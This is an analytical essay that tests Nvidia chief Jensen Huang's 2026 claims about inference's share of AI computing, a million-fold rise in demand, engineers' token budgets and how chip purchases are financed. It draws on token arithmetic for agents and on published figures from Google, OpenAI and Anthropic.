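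Outside the laboratories, the big internet companies use much of the computing to rank search results, choose advertisements and recommend videos, rather than to run chatbots or agents. On the November 2025 call, Kress said that the shift to GPUs and generative AI in such existing work made up roughly half of Nvidia's long-term opportunity. A recommendation system runs whenever someone opens an app, so it takes a lot of inference. It also takes training. On the same call, Huang gave the example of a Meta advertising model that the company trains on large GPU clusters. If recommendations push inference past half of the world's AI computing, Huang's statement about inference would be true, but not for the reason he gave, which was that AI has learned to do productive work.

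In broader figures published in November 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey forecasts that data centers' capacity for inference will grow from about 21 gigawatts in 2025 to about 93 gigawatts in 2030, according to 冀. Inference's share of AI computing would rise from 47% to about 60%. If the rest is training, it would also grow, from about 24 gigawatts to about 62. If both grew at steady rates, inference would pass training between the middle of 2026 and early 2027. McKinsey's figures support Huang's claim that AI computing is shifting toward inference, but not that inference had far exceeded training by March 2026. The figures are also partly a forecast, and they measure the power capacity of data centers rather than how much computing the chips do.

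Positron AI, which makes inference servers, gives a higher figure, saying that inference is now two thirds of AI workloads (Knight, 2026, *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*). A workload could mean a job, a customer's application or an hour of chip time, and the share would be different for each. Like Nvidia, Positron has a commercial interest in a high number.

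The highest estimate is that inference accounts for 80–90% of AI's energy consumption, a figure that Hart (2026), in *AI Inference Consumes 80-90% Energy, Driving Industry Collaboration*, attributes to a United Nations University institute. Energy is only an indirect measure of computing, because a chip that is waiting for memory draws power while performing few operations, and an old chip uses more electricity per operation than a new one.

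The laboratories' figures make it hard to interpret the 80–90% energy estimate as the share of chip time spent serving users. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use 20–30% of the world's AI computing and spend 30% of it on serving, the global share can't exceed 79–86% even if nobody else trains models, and Google and Meta certainly do. The estimate may still be right if it counts generation during research as inference, or if inference uses a much larger share of power than of chip time.

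### Growth in tokens without a change in the split

Evidence that people are using far more tokens doesn't show whether inference's share of computing grew, because newer machines generate more tokens from the same share of chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with tests of how fast each type of chip runs models for agents. The number of tokens the world's chips could generate in such work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If operators had kept the same proportion of their chips on inference and used them equally well, they could still have served 4.6 times as many tokens at the end of the year.

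Only growth beyond that requires a larger share of the chips. There are signs of such growth. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Emberson and Sevilla (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Operators can respond by moving chips from training to serving, which would raise inference's share. The share need not change if they instead raise prices, limit how much each customer uses or switch to smaller models.

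### Why chip orders can't reveal the split

Nvidia's order book is a poor guide to the split between training and inference because customers can use the same racks for both. On its August 2025 earnings call, NVIDIA (2025) named OpenAI, Meta and the French company Mistral as users of its Grace Blackwell racks both for training new models and for serving existing ones. The more customers value this flexibility, the less their orders show how they will use the machines.

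A chip's work can also change as it gets older. Kress said in November that Nvidia chips from six years earlier were still running at full capacity. A laboratory may buy a rack for a large training run, use it for experiments once a faster one arrives, and later use it to answer customers' questions. An order form that listed the rack's purpose as training would be accurate only for the first year.

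Sales of networking equipment are only weak evidence of the split between training and inference. Training a large model requires a fast network across the whole cluster, because thousands of chips adjust the same parameters, while copies of a finished model can work separately. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia's networking revenue rose 162% from a year earlier, compared with 56% for its computing products. That growth could reflect training, but it could also reflect inference, because networking revenue includes NVLink, the connection inside the rack, which Nvidia promotes heavily for inference.

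CPU orders don't clearly show how much computing is inference either. According to 冀, Intel says that data centers have about one CPU for every eight GPUs in training and one for every four in inference, and that agents may bring the ratio close to one to one. A rise in CPU orders could therefore indicate a shift to inference, but it could also come from laboratories training models, because reinforcement learning for coding needs CPUs too.

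Orders for inference-only chips would be more informative, but they would give only a minimum for the amount of inference. In March, Huang said Nvidia's Groq-based racks would ship in about the third quarter of 2026, so the company's sales at the time of his speech couldn't have included them. If customers follow his advice to use Groq for at most about a quarter of a data center, they will still do most of their inference on ordinary GPUs.

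The companies that operate the chips could measure the split directly. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a method for doing so, though they designed it to verify that laboratories have slowed down their work on more capable models. Each company would log the GPU-hours, chip type, model and kind of work for each computing job. The log would separate research and development, inference for customers, and inference inside the company, the category that makes Anthropic's accounts hard to interpret. In their hypothetical example of a laboratory that hasn't slowed down, 66% of computing goes to research on capabilities. They think strict auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

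## Did reasoning models and agents raise computing demand a million-fold?

Huang got his million-fold figure by multiplying a 10,000-fold rise in the computing needed for the work by a 100-fold rise in usage, both over two years. He cited no source for either number. He then told the audience, "It is the feeling that we all have," according to Nvidia's transcript.

Other versions of the claim are weaker. The "last few years" in Nvidia's live blog could start before ChatGPT. In May, Huang told a conference that an AI that plans and uses tools needs "like 1,000x more" computing than generative AI, according to a transcript from the Milken Institute (2026), an American think tank. He multiplied this by 100 times as many people, which gives 100,000, a tenth of the March figure. A hundred times as many people can't be literally right either. The world has about 8 billion people, so a 100-fold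 rise would mean that at most about 80 million wanted to use AI two years earlier, but ChatGPT alone had more users than that by the end of 2023.

Huang seems to have reached the 10,000 by multiplying two hundredfold increases. Nvidia was already saying in March 2025 that reasoning models generate a hundred times more tokens, according to *NVIDIA at GTC 2025* (2025). All-In's *Jensen Huang LIVE* (2026), a summary of a podcast episode he appeared on three days after the 2026 keynote, ties the 10,000 to the move from generative AI to reasoning and then to agents. Agents would therefore have to account for the second hundredfold increase.

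### Three jobs compared

The three example jobs below make the first factor easier to judge. They all run on the same model, and their sizes are invented but realistic.

The first is a chat answer. The question and the provider's standing instructions come to 700 tokens, and the model writes 300.

The second is the same question put to a reasoning model, which writes 10,000 tokens of intermediate steps before its 300-token answer. Olmo 3 wrote about as many intermediate tokens per answer in training. Total tokens rise 11-fold, and tokens written rise 34-fold. Nvidia's hundredfold increase would take about 30,000 tokens of reasoning for an answer this short. A hard mathematics problem can take that many, but a request for a recipe should need fewer.

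The third is a session with a coding agent. It starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, descriptions of tools and source files. In each round the model writes 500 tokens, perhaps a command to run some tests, and the agent's software adds 1,500 tokens of results. The model itself remembers nothing between rounds, so the software sends it the whole conversation every time. By round 50, the model is reading 118,000 tokens in order to write 500. Over R rounds it reads

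20,000 × R + 2,000 × R × (R − 1) / 2

tokens, which is 3.45 million for 50 rounds. The second term grows with the square of the number of rounds, so long sessions use far more tokens than short ones.

The costs are based on assumed prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, with a 90% discount on text the provider has stored from an earlier round.

| | Chat answer | Reasoning answer | Coding session |
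|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read for the first time | 700 | 700 | 118,000 |
| Tokens reread | 0 | 0 | 3,332,000 |
| Tokens written | 300 | 10,300 | 25,000 |
| Total tokens | 1,000 | 11,000 | 3,475,000 |
| Cost | $0.007 | $0.16 | $1.73 |
| Cost relative to chat | 1 | 24 | 262 |

The session uses about 3,500 times as many tokens as the chat answer. That general scale matches the findings of *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a large study in which coding agents used orders of magnitude more tokens than chat or reasoning tasks did. Even with caching, the tokens the agents read cost more in total than the tokens they wrote. The same is true of the invented session, where reading makes up 78% of the cost.

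A longer session on a demanding job can reach Huang's 10,000-fold rise in tokens. With 100 rounds instead of 50, the model reads 11.9 million tokens and writes 50,000, about 12,000 times the chat answer. In practice, the conversation may outgrow the amount of text the model can take in, and the agent's software then has to shorten it.

Teams of agents can multiply this further. If a main agent divides a job among four others, each has its own conversation, with its own instructions and files to read. Four sessions like the one in the table would use about 14 million tokens, plus whatever the agents write to each other. But they may also do four times as much work, in which case the computing per piece of work hasn't changed.

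### Tokens counted and tokens computed

Nearly all the tokens in the coding session are text the model has already processed. If the provider keeps the KV cache between rounds, the chips need to process only the new tokens, 118,000 read and 25,000 written. That is 143 times as many as in the chat answer, compared with 3,500 times without caching. In the 100-round session, caching reduces the ratio from about 12,000 to 268.

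Even with caching, a long conversation adds work. At this session's average length, attention takes about as much arithmetic as the rest of the model. Including attention, the session takes a little under 300 times as much arithmetic as the chat answer.

Chip time is harder to estimate because decode speed depends on memory. If the chip spends most of its decode time fetching the model's parameters, that time rises in proportion to the tokens written, or about 83-fold. But for each token the agent writes, the chip must also read the cache of a conversation some 80 times as long as the chat. If reading the cache took nearly all the time in both jobs, decode time would rise several thousand-fold. Real systems fall somewhere between, depending on how compactly the model stores its cache and how many users share a chip.

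Without the discount for stored text, the 50-round session would cost $10.73 instead of $1.73. Huang used tokens and computing interchangeably in the keynote ("the amount of tokens, the amount of compute necessary"), but for an agent the two can differ by a factor of ten or more. His figure of 10,000 is plausible for tokens in a long session. For computing, a few hundred is more likely, and a few thousand is possible if the cache is large and takes substantial resources to read.

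The number of tokens a job takes also isn't fixed. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared how much agents spent on coding tasks when the instructions varied, and found that careful instructions could save substantially on some tasks. It also predicted the cost of a new task from a cheap trial. Agents are worse at this. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, their forecasts of their own token use correlated only weakly to moderately with the real figures. A company that can't predict what a job will cost may pay for many tokens it doesn't need, and these still count toward demand.

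### Why the two factors don't multiply

Even if 10,000 is right for a long coding session, Huang can't multiply it by the growth in all usage, because total demand is the number of requests times the average computing per request. Suppose that one request in a hundred is now an agent session that uses 10,000 times as much computing as a chat answer, and the rest are still chat answers. Average computing per request is then about 100 times what it was, and with 100 times as many requests, total demand rises about 10,000-fold. It would rise a million-fold only if nearly every request were now a long agent session.

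*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* describes agents' token use as heavy-tailed, meaning that a small number of runs account for a large part of the total. Anyone who treats a typical heavy job as the average will overestimate total token use.

It is also unclear whether Huang's phrase "the work" means a single request or a finished program. A programmer in early 2024 might have asked a chatbot 50 questions to finish the job that an agent now does in one session. Those questions would have taken about 50,000 tokens, so the agent uses about 70 times as many tokens per finished program, compared with 3,500 times as many per request. The extra tokens partly replace the time the programmer would have spent copying code, running tests and reading error messages.

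"Usage" is just as vague. If it means people or requests, multiplying the two figures at least makes sense. If it means tokens, the 100-fold increase already includes the longer answers and the rereading, so multiplying it by 10,000 counts them twice.

### What Google's totals show

Total token counts avoid these difficulties because they include both factors. Google has published the most useful series. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), the text of a speech by the company's chief executive, gives 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion in May 2025 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The total rose about 49-fold in the first year and about 7-fold in the second, or about 330-fold over both. This period is almost the same as Huang's and ends two months after his speech.

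In May 2024, Google was already processing 3,000 times the 3.2 billion tokens a month that a million-fold rise to the same level would require. The official Chinese figure for March 2026 is 140 trillion tokens a day. A million-fold rise would mean that the whole of China used 140 million tokens a day two years earlier, enough for one short chat answer a day for every 10,000 people.

The growth wasn't steady. Google reported 980 trillion tokens for June 2025, more than double the figure for May, and 1.3 quadrillion that autumn. The Decoder, an AI news site, pointed out that growth had slowed by then, to roughly 7% a month on these figures. Growth then sped up to about 14% a month, bringing the monthly figure to 3.2 quadrillion by the following May.

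The Decoder also objected that such totals mostly reflect computing effort, not real use. Google's users can hardly have doubled the number of questions they asked between May and June 2025. Google also writes AI summaries for people who only wanted a list of websites, and Pichai says these summaries have more than 2.5 billion monthly users. This is a serious objection to using the totals to judge how popular or useful AI is, but it matters less for Huang's claim, which was about computing effort.

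Pichai also gave figures for usage, as distinct from tokens. The Gemini app, Google's chatbot, went from 400 million monthly users to more than 900 million in a year, while daily requests rose more than sevenfold, so the average user was making about three times as many requests. Two years of sevenfold growth would multiply requests by 49, so a 100-fold rise in usage isn't far-fetched if it means requests. Most of that rise would come from people using AI more often rather than from new users.

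The clearest sign of agents is the token use of Google's own developers. Their internal AI tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion a day by the time of the speech in May, or about 90 trillion a month. That is about nine times as many as all of Google's products processed two years earlier. It was still only about 3% of the company's total, so agents could grow much more before they made up most of it.

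Business customers' use has also grown rapidly. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor who writes about the finances of AI, is one of several people who have calculated growth rates from such disclosures. An earlier Tunguz post on Google's results for the last quarter of 2025 quotes the company as saying that customers with direct access to its models were using more than 10 billion tokens a minute, up from 7 billion a quarter before. This is about 430 trillion a month (the post mistakenly calls it an annual rate), or 52 times Tunguz's figure for December 2024. Pichai's figure for May 2026 is 19 billion a minute, which makes the rise about 100-fold in the 17 months from December 2024.

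Microsoft's disclosure in the same post is less helpful. The company expected more than 250 customers to use over a trillion tokens each in a year, and Google now counts more than 375 that have done so. These numbers show that there are many large customers, but without an earlier count they don't show how fast demand grew.

### What a token count leaves out

Google's total includes tokens from large and small models, which take very different amounts of computing per token, and Pichai doesn't break it down by model. Google's computing grew less than 330-fold if it moved simple questions to smaller models, and more if it moved search to larger ones.

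But model size can't plausibly make up the difference. To get from 330 to a million, the average token would have to take 3,000 times as much computing as in 2024. By Huang's account, the reasoning model o1 was not much larger than earlier models.

Caching probably has the opposite effect on the figure if Google counts reread tokens in full, since they make up 96% of the invented coding session. The total also combines tokens read with tokens written, although writing a token takes far more chip time than reading one. An agent that reads a million tokens and writes a thousand adds as many tokens to the total as one that reads a thousand and writes a million.

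The 330-fold figure suggests how large a rise a very large operator saw over the period, although it doesn't measure computing directly. Huang's million-fold claim is about 3,000 times as large.

### How much the chips could deliver

The supply of chips limits how much AI people could have used. Nvidia's data center revenue rose about 3.4-fold, from about $18 billion in the quarter ending in January 2024 to $62.3 billion in the quarter ending in January 2026. If each dollar also bought 50 times as much output by the end of that period, the largest efficiency gain Nvidia advertises for the newer machines, the output of a quarter's purchases would have risen 170-fold.

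Quarterly sales aren't the same as the number of chips in operation, since older chips keep running and the total can grow faster than new purchases. Operators may also have moved chips from training to inference, and other companies make chips too. Even with generous allowances for all of this, the result stays far below a million. Let the world's stock of chips grow tenfold in value, let every chip produce 50 times as much per dollar, including the old ones, and let inference go from 40% of the work to all of it:

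10 × 50 × 2.5 = 1,250

All three assumptions are too favorable. At the rate Li estimated, 4.6-fold a year, the world's capacity to generate tokens for agents would grow only 21-fold in two years.

Google's 330-fold rise is compatible with these limits because one company can grow faster than the world's capacity. In May 2024 Google was using only part of its computing for language models, and it could move chips from other work. Its total also includes cached tokens, which take little chip time to process.

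### What a million could mean

Huang spoke of computing demand, which can exceed supply. On the most favorable reading of his claim, people may have wanted a million times as much computing as in 2024 and received only a small part of it. Emberson and Sevilla estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than capacity, which supports the direction of his claim.

The gap between supply and demand would have to be enormous, though. If the two were roughly in balance in March 2024 and supply then grew by the overgenerous estimate of 1,250-fold, a million-fold rise in demand would leave customers with one token for every 800 they wanted. If supply grew 21-fold, they would get one in nearly 50,000. With a shortage that large, services would have to turn away nearly everyone or raise prices beyond most customers' reach. But hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots at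 the time, many of them without paying.

Demand also depends on price. A programmer might start a hundred agents on the same bug and keep the best result if they were free, but might start only two at $1.73 a session. The amount of computing people would use for free may well have risen a million-fold, but no one would buy server racks to meet that demand.

A million-fold rise is easier to find in one person's work. A programmer who asked one short question a day in 2024 and now has agents run 100 sessions of 100 rounds each day would have gone from using 1,000 tokens a day to 1.2 billion. At the prices assumed above, each session would cost about $4.90, for a daily total of $490. That is expensive but no longer unheard of, as OpenAI's figures for its own staff show. The programmer's use of computing would have risen much less than token use, because with caching the chips process only about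 27 million of those tokens from scratch.

For the sales forecast to hold, demand only has to grow faster than the output each dollar buys. If demand rose 330-fold while efficiency improved 50-fold, spending could increase more than sixfold. Google's total is an imperfect proxy for demand from Nvidia's customers, because it includes cached tokens and Google designs many of its own chips. But growth of several hundred-fold still supports the claim that demand is outpacing efficiency.

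### Half an engineer's pay in tokens

Toward the end of the keynote, Huang predicted that every engineer at Nvidia would need an annual token budget, a claim that is easier to check. Engineers would earn "a few hundred thousand dollars" in base pay, and he would give them "probably half of that on top of it as tokens" so that each could do ten times as much. He added that job candidates in Silicon Valley were already asking how many tokens came with a position.

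For a base salary of $300,000, the budget would be $150,000 a year, or about $650 for each of 230 working days. That would pay for about 375 of the 50-round coding sessions every day. No one can supervise that many sessions or check their results. The budget makes sense only if agents do most of their work unattended, or if the engineer uses much more expensive models.

OpenAI's researchers have gone past this level. In its September report *Research acceleration* (2026), the company said its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The figure for late March, shortly after Huang's speech, was $14, according to Tunguz's post on the report. A second OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026) and dated 18 November, put the median for October at $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish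 nearly half of tasks* (2026). All these figures value the tokens at OpenAI's list prices for customers.

| 2026 | Median per day | Over 230 working days | Share of a $300,000 salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | $3,200 | 1% |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $138,000 | 46% |
| October | $2,400 | $552,000 | 184% |

When Huang spoke, even the typical OpenAI researcher used far less than his "half." Five months later his figure was about right for that group, and by October it was much too low. He was right about the direction, at least at this one company.

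The same figures also count against his claim that demand had already risen a million-fold by March. OpenAI's steepest growth came after the speech. At the prices assumed above, $14 a day buys about three of the 100-round sessions, or 34 million tokens. That is 34,000 times as many as one short question a day would use, for someone who works at the center of the industry.

The recent pace that Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* matches the rise from $600 to $2,400 in about two months. It can't last long, because twelve more doublings would bring the median researcher's use to almost $10 million a day.

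More agents running at once explain part of the increase. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, and The Rundown AI gives 5.7 per researcher for October. That is less than a doubling, while median spending quadrupled, though the two aren't directly comparable because the workday figures are averages. Median spending may have grown faster because the typical researcher was catching up with the heavy users, or because each hour of an agent's work used more tokens or more expensive ones.

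### Why OpenAI isn't typical

OpenAI pays only for the computing its researchers use, not the list price of $2,400 a day, which includes a profit margin. When its chips are fully booked, the list price may be a fair measure of what OpenAI gives up, since it could have sold the same tokens to a customer. When the chips would otherwise be idle, the real cost is much lower.

The staff also have unusual work and skills. AI research involves a lot of code, many experiments that agents can start and monitor, and results that a computer can often score. OpenAI sells coding agents, so it has the expertise to use them well and a commercial reason to publicize heavy use. Even inside the company, growth varies by job. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, while the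 median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many.

Their study, which uses data from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, also offers the best available comparison with people outside the company. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, while adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who weren't software developers. Somewhat more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point in a week. At OpenAI, over two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI. Someone who runs one agent at a time and waits for it to finish would struggle to spend $650 a day.

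But outside users were giving agents bigger jobs. The share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold between the start and middle of the year. A few such tasks can use more tokens than months of chat.

OpenAI's staff seem to think agents are worth a large part of a salary. In a survey of 101 people that The Rundown AI describes, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. On a team of ten, the remaining six would trade four salaries for agents, or about two thirds of a salary each, which is more than Huang's half. But the question was hypothetical, and the respondents don't pay their colleagues' salaries.

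Figures for ordinary companies are scarce. Pichai said in May that many companies were "already blowing through their annual token budgets". If those budgets covered the calendar year, the companies were spending at more than two and a half times the planned rate. He gave no amounts, so the budgets may have been a few hundred dollars per engineer or tens of thousands. He was also promoting a cheaper model and advised companies to save money by moving most of their work to it.

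An engineer who ran ten of the 50-round sessions every working day would use about $4,000 of tokens a year. That is a little over 1% of a $300,000 salary, close to what the median OpenAI researcher was using in late March. If ordinary engineers follow the same path as OpenAI's, a million of them with annual token budgets of $150,000 would spend $150 billion a year. But their employers would have to fund this from their own budgets and, unlike OpenAI, would pay the provider's price.

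## Were customers short of computing power, and who was paying for it?

When an employer gives its engineers tokens, it pays an AI company, which rents computers from a cloud company, which buys racks from Nvidia. Huang's flywheel, in which more computing brings in revenue that pays for still more, depends on these payments. It requires AI companies both to be short of chips and to earn enough to pay for more, and one could have been true without the other. The companies might have been short of chips while investors and lenders paid for them, or they might have been earning well with chips to spare.

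### Rental prices and sold-out clouds

Huang had been describing a shortage since at least November 2025, when he said in Nvidia's results announcement that "cloud GPUs are sold out". According to VectorShift's summary of that day's earnings call, cloud providers' Blackwell, Hopper and Ampere chips were all fully in use, and power, financing, memory and chip manufacturing limited growth. Financing differs from the other limits because a customer who wants chips may be unable to raise the money to buy them.

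At GTC, Huang said that "spot pricing is skyrocketing", according to Nvidia's transcript. The spot price is what a customer pays to rent a chip at short notice, without a long contract. Huang didn't say which chip he meant, how much its price had risen or since when.

A small shortage can cause a steep rise in spot prices, because the largest customers reserve their computing years ahead. Suppose customers have reserved 90 of every 100 chips, and demand rises from 100 chips to 105. Customers without reservations now want 15 chips, but only 10 are available. Demand has risen 5% overall but 50% on the spot market. A small fall in demand has the opposite effect, so spot prices are a good early sign that demand has changed but a poor measure of how much.

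Huang's remark about Ampere came roughly 40 minutes earlier in the speech. He said the rental price of these six-year-old chips was rising because so many programs run on CUDA and because Nvidia keeps improving the software. He presented this as evidence that Nvidia's machines last, not that customers were short of them.

A shortage explains the price better. If a new chip does the work of eight old ones and rents for $4 an hour, a customer has little reason to pay more than 50 cents an hour for an old one. Better software doesn't remove that limit if it speeds up the new chips as well. But once the new chips have sold out, customers can't rent one instead, so an old chip can rent for much more. A rising Ampere price would therefore be stronger evidence of a shortage than a rising price for the newest chips, which people may want because they are better. How much stronger depends on the size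 of the rise, which Huang didn't give. "Going up" could also describe a slight recovery after years of falling prices.

The analyst who covered the conference for Constellation Research had the opposite impression of how well the machines hold their value, writing that anyone who had built an AI data center a year earlier would already have "buyer's remorse" because the new systems were so much better. Both views can be true, because the owner of an old rack may collect a higher rent than last year and still earn less per dollar invested than a competitor who waited.

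Investors treated GPU rental as a risky business later in the year. In October 2026, shares of the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell 15–20% in a week, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about neocloud finance (Parekh, 2026). A company that owns GPUs should be able to borrow cheaply if rents are soaring and likely to stay high. One explanation for the high yield is that CoreWeave rents out much of its capacity at prices fixed in advance, so it gains little when spot prices rise. Another is that bondholders expected the shortage to end before the bonds fell due.

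### Whether inference was what people lacked

Huang told the GTC audience that OpenAI was "completely compute constrained", and that bringing it to Amazon's cloud would give it more capacity. The laboratories' contracts fit this description. Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, and OpenAI later took 20-year leases on a site in Ohio. These contracts show that the companies expected to need more computing power, which may differ from what they lacked at the time.

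They also don't show what the computing was for. A laboratory short of chips for its experiments looks the same from outside as one turning customers away, since both sign large contracts and rent whatever is available.

Anthropic's accounts show how much room a laboratory may have to shift computing power between research and customers. Serving customers is estimated to have accounted for less than a third of its computing costs in the first half of 2026. If the chips were interchangeable, Anthropic could have moved half of its research computing to customers and at least doubled its capacity to serve them, without buying anything. It evidently didn't, so either few paying customers were going unserved or the company thought research was worth more than the sales it was missing.

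The second possibility is compatible with the flywheel, because Huang said that more computing would make the models smarter as well as raise revenue. But the loop then takes longer and is less certain, because research earns money only if the next model is better and people pay for it, whereas serving a waiting customer earns money that day.

The same accounts contain the best support for Huang's claim that computing brings in revenue. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the half-year and spent less than about $3 billion on computing to serve customers, so each dollar of that computing came with at least $5.50 in revenue. This is an average, and the next dollar might have brought in much less. Customers may have paid so much because they preferred Anthropic's models, not because tokens were scarce. But with a margin that wide, another rack for serving customers would pay for itself even if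 it earned far less than the average, provided customers were waiting.

Usage limits and price rises would tie the shortage to inference more directly, but some limits are better evidence than others. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so the provider loses money on its heaviest users even when it has spare chips. At the prices assumed in the last section, ten coding sessions a day would cost about $380 a month, so a provider charging $20 would want to cap them. A limit on customers who pay by the token is stronger evidence of a shortage, because the provider gives up revenue each time it refuses a request. A price rise for an existing model is also strong evidence, because the cost of running a model normally falls as hardware and software improve.

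The clearest statement about paying customers in 2026 came from Pichai, who in May described companies that were using up their token budgets early. Those companies were short of money rather than computing power, and more chips would help them only by making tokens cheaper. Emberson and Sevilla's estimate that demand for tokens was outgrowing capacity is better evidence of an inference shortage, but it was a projection of a future shortage, not a count of customers turned away.

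### A billion dollars a week

Huang's strongest evidence that computing generates revenue was his statement that the laboratories' revenues were increasing by $1 billion or $2 billion a week. He told analysts that no start-up in history had grown so fast, according to Constellation Research.

The literal reading can't be right, because Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A company whose weekly sales started at zero and rose by $1 billion every week would take in about $350 billion in half a year.

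Anthropic's total also offers a way to test the more natural reading, that Huang meant run-rate revenue. If the run-rate starts the year at R and rises by g every week, its average over 26 weeks is R + 13g. Half a year's revenue is half of that:

16.3 = R / 2 + 6.5 × g (in billions of dollars)

Each weekly increase then implies a particular starting point.

| Weekly rise in run-rate | Run-rate at the start of January | Run-rate at the end of June |
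|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $26.1 billion | $39.1 billion |
| $1 billion | $19.6 billion | $45.6 billion |
| $1.5 billion | $13.1 billion | $52.1 billion |
| $2 billion | $6.6 billion | $58.6 billion |

So Huang's range fits Anthropic on its own if it began the year with a run-rate between about $7 billion and $20 billion. A steady rise of more than $2.5 billion a week is impossible, because it would imply a negative starting figure. Growth was probably uneven, and if it was slow in January and fast in June, the weekly rise in March may have been below the half-year average. But Huang was also speaking of OpenAI, and two companies can reach $1 billion more easily than one.

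His words could also refer to the companies' total weekly revenue. Anthropic's sales averaged about $630 million a week in the first half. For the two companies to take in a combined $1 billion a week, OpenAI would have needed about $370 million a week, or $19 billion a year. For a combined $2 billion, it would have needed more than twice Anthropic's average. The lower figure is plausible, but the remark would then describe the size of the two businesses, not their growth, and his comparison with every earlier start-up would be much weaker.

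The comparison makes the most sense if the figures are run-rates, and that reading is compatible with the half-year total of one of the two companies. But it doesn't mean the laboratories had the money, because a run-rate is calculated as if customers will keep spending as they did in the latest month, and a business that pays for tokens as it uses them can cut back the next day.

### Investors, cloud companies and lenders

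The money for computing came partly from users and partly from the $150 billion that investors had put into AI start-ups. Huang said the sum was so large because every one of these companies needs computing, "and lots and lots of it". He offered this as a sign of demand, but it also shows that investors rather than customers funded much of the start-ups' spending.

The hyperscalers are still Nvidia's biggest buyers, and they have large profits from older businesses to spend. But in the quarter to October 2026, data center sales to everyone else were 195% higher than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer. Based on the growth in total data center sales, sales to hyperscalers rose about 71%. Nvidia's sales are therefore growing faster among buyers who, apart from governments and large industrial companies, mostly have less cash and weaker credit than the hyperscalers.

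Tunguz (2026) noticed the same pattern in August, when sales to hyperscalers had grown 13% in a quarter and sales to everyone else 25%. Tunguz argued that Nvidia was financing part of the difference by letting customers pay later. Its average wait for payment had risen from 45 days to 60, and customers owed it $63 billion. At 45 days, they would have owed about $48 billion, so slower payment amounts to roughly $15 billion of extra credit. Some of that may only reflect large shipments late in the quarter that customers had not yet had time to pay for.

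Even the hyperscalers now borrow heavily. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Hyperscalers would spend about $240 billion a year with Nvidia at the October quarter's pace. The bonds alone could cover that, but the companies also have to pay for buildings, power and other chips, and they fund some of their spending from profits.

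According to Reuters, the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its Financial Stability Report and warned that this makes trouble in one part of the system more likely to spread. It was judging the risk to banks and investors, not whether people want AI. Customers can need computing and still finance it in a way that fails, in which case Nvidia loses sales just as it would if they had never needed it.

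### Nvidia's money behind its customers

"Circular" financing usually means that a supplier gives money to a customer who then buys the supplier's products. Investors were already worried about it four months before Huang's speech. Fortune (2025) quoted the analyst Daniel Newman as saying that investors were asking, "Is this demand real?" In the November 2025 deal, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy its $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, a large buyer of Nvidia's racks.

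A simplified example shows why such deals appeal to Nvidia and why they make its sales harder to interpret. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends all of it on Nvidia's racks. At a gross margin of 75%, about what the company reports, the racks cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to supply. It records $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit, and it owns a stake that has in effect cost it $2.5 billion. If the start-up succeeds, Nvidia gains from both the sale and the stake. If it fails, Nvidia writes off a $10 billion stake, but its cash loss is only $2.5 billion. The racks can do useful work in either case, but the sale doesn't show whether anyone else would have paid for them.

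Anthropic's customers paid it $16.3 billion in six months, more than Nvidia and Microsoft together had agreed to invest in it. The objection that Nvidia is funding its own customers is stronger for companies with little revenue.

Nvidia's stakes in other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the data center developer SB Energy, were worth about $100 billion by the summer of 2026, according to both Tunguz and Parekh. That value can rise without Nvidia paying anything, so one can't subtract it from Nvidia's sales to find the demand that Nvidia didn't finance. Only about $7 billion of what Nvidia had invested or agreed to invest went directly to companies that rent out AI computing. Parekh explains that this money covers the part of a project that lenders won't finance, so a fairly small stake can make a much larger purchase possible.

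### The $118 billion of guarantees

Nvidia also promises to pay if certain partners can't. It reported guarantees of as much as $118 billion in financial commentary filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 17 November 2026, up from $108.5 billion a quarter earlier. That is the most Nvidia could owe, and only if partners defaulted and other conditions applied, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

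Up to $105 billion of the guarantees is for a single project, the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, which SB Energy is developing and OpenAI will lease. Nvidia's guarantees for other partners' data center leases came to $3.5 billion in August, according to Jon Peddie Research. Together with the Ohio guarantee, they make up the $108.5 billion total. If the Ohio figure hasn't changed, the other guarantees had reached $13 billion by November, nearly four times the August amount.

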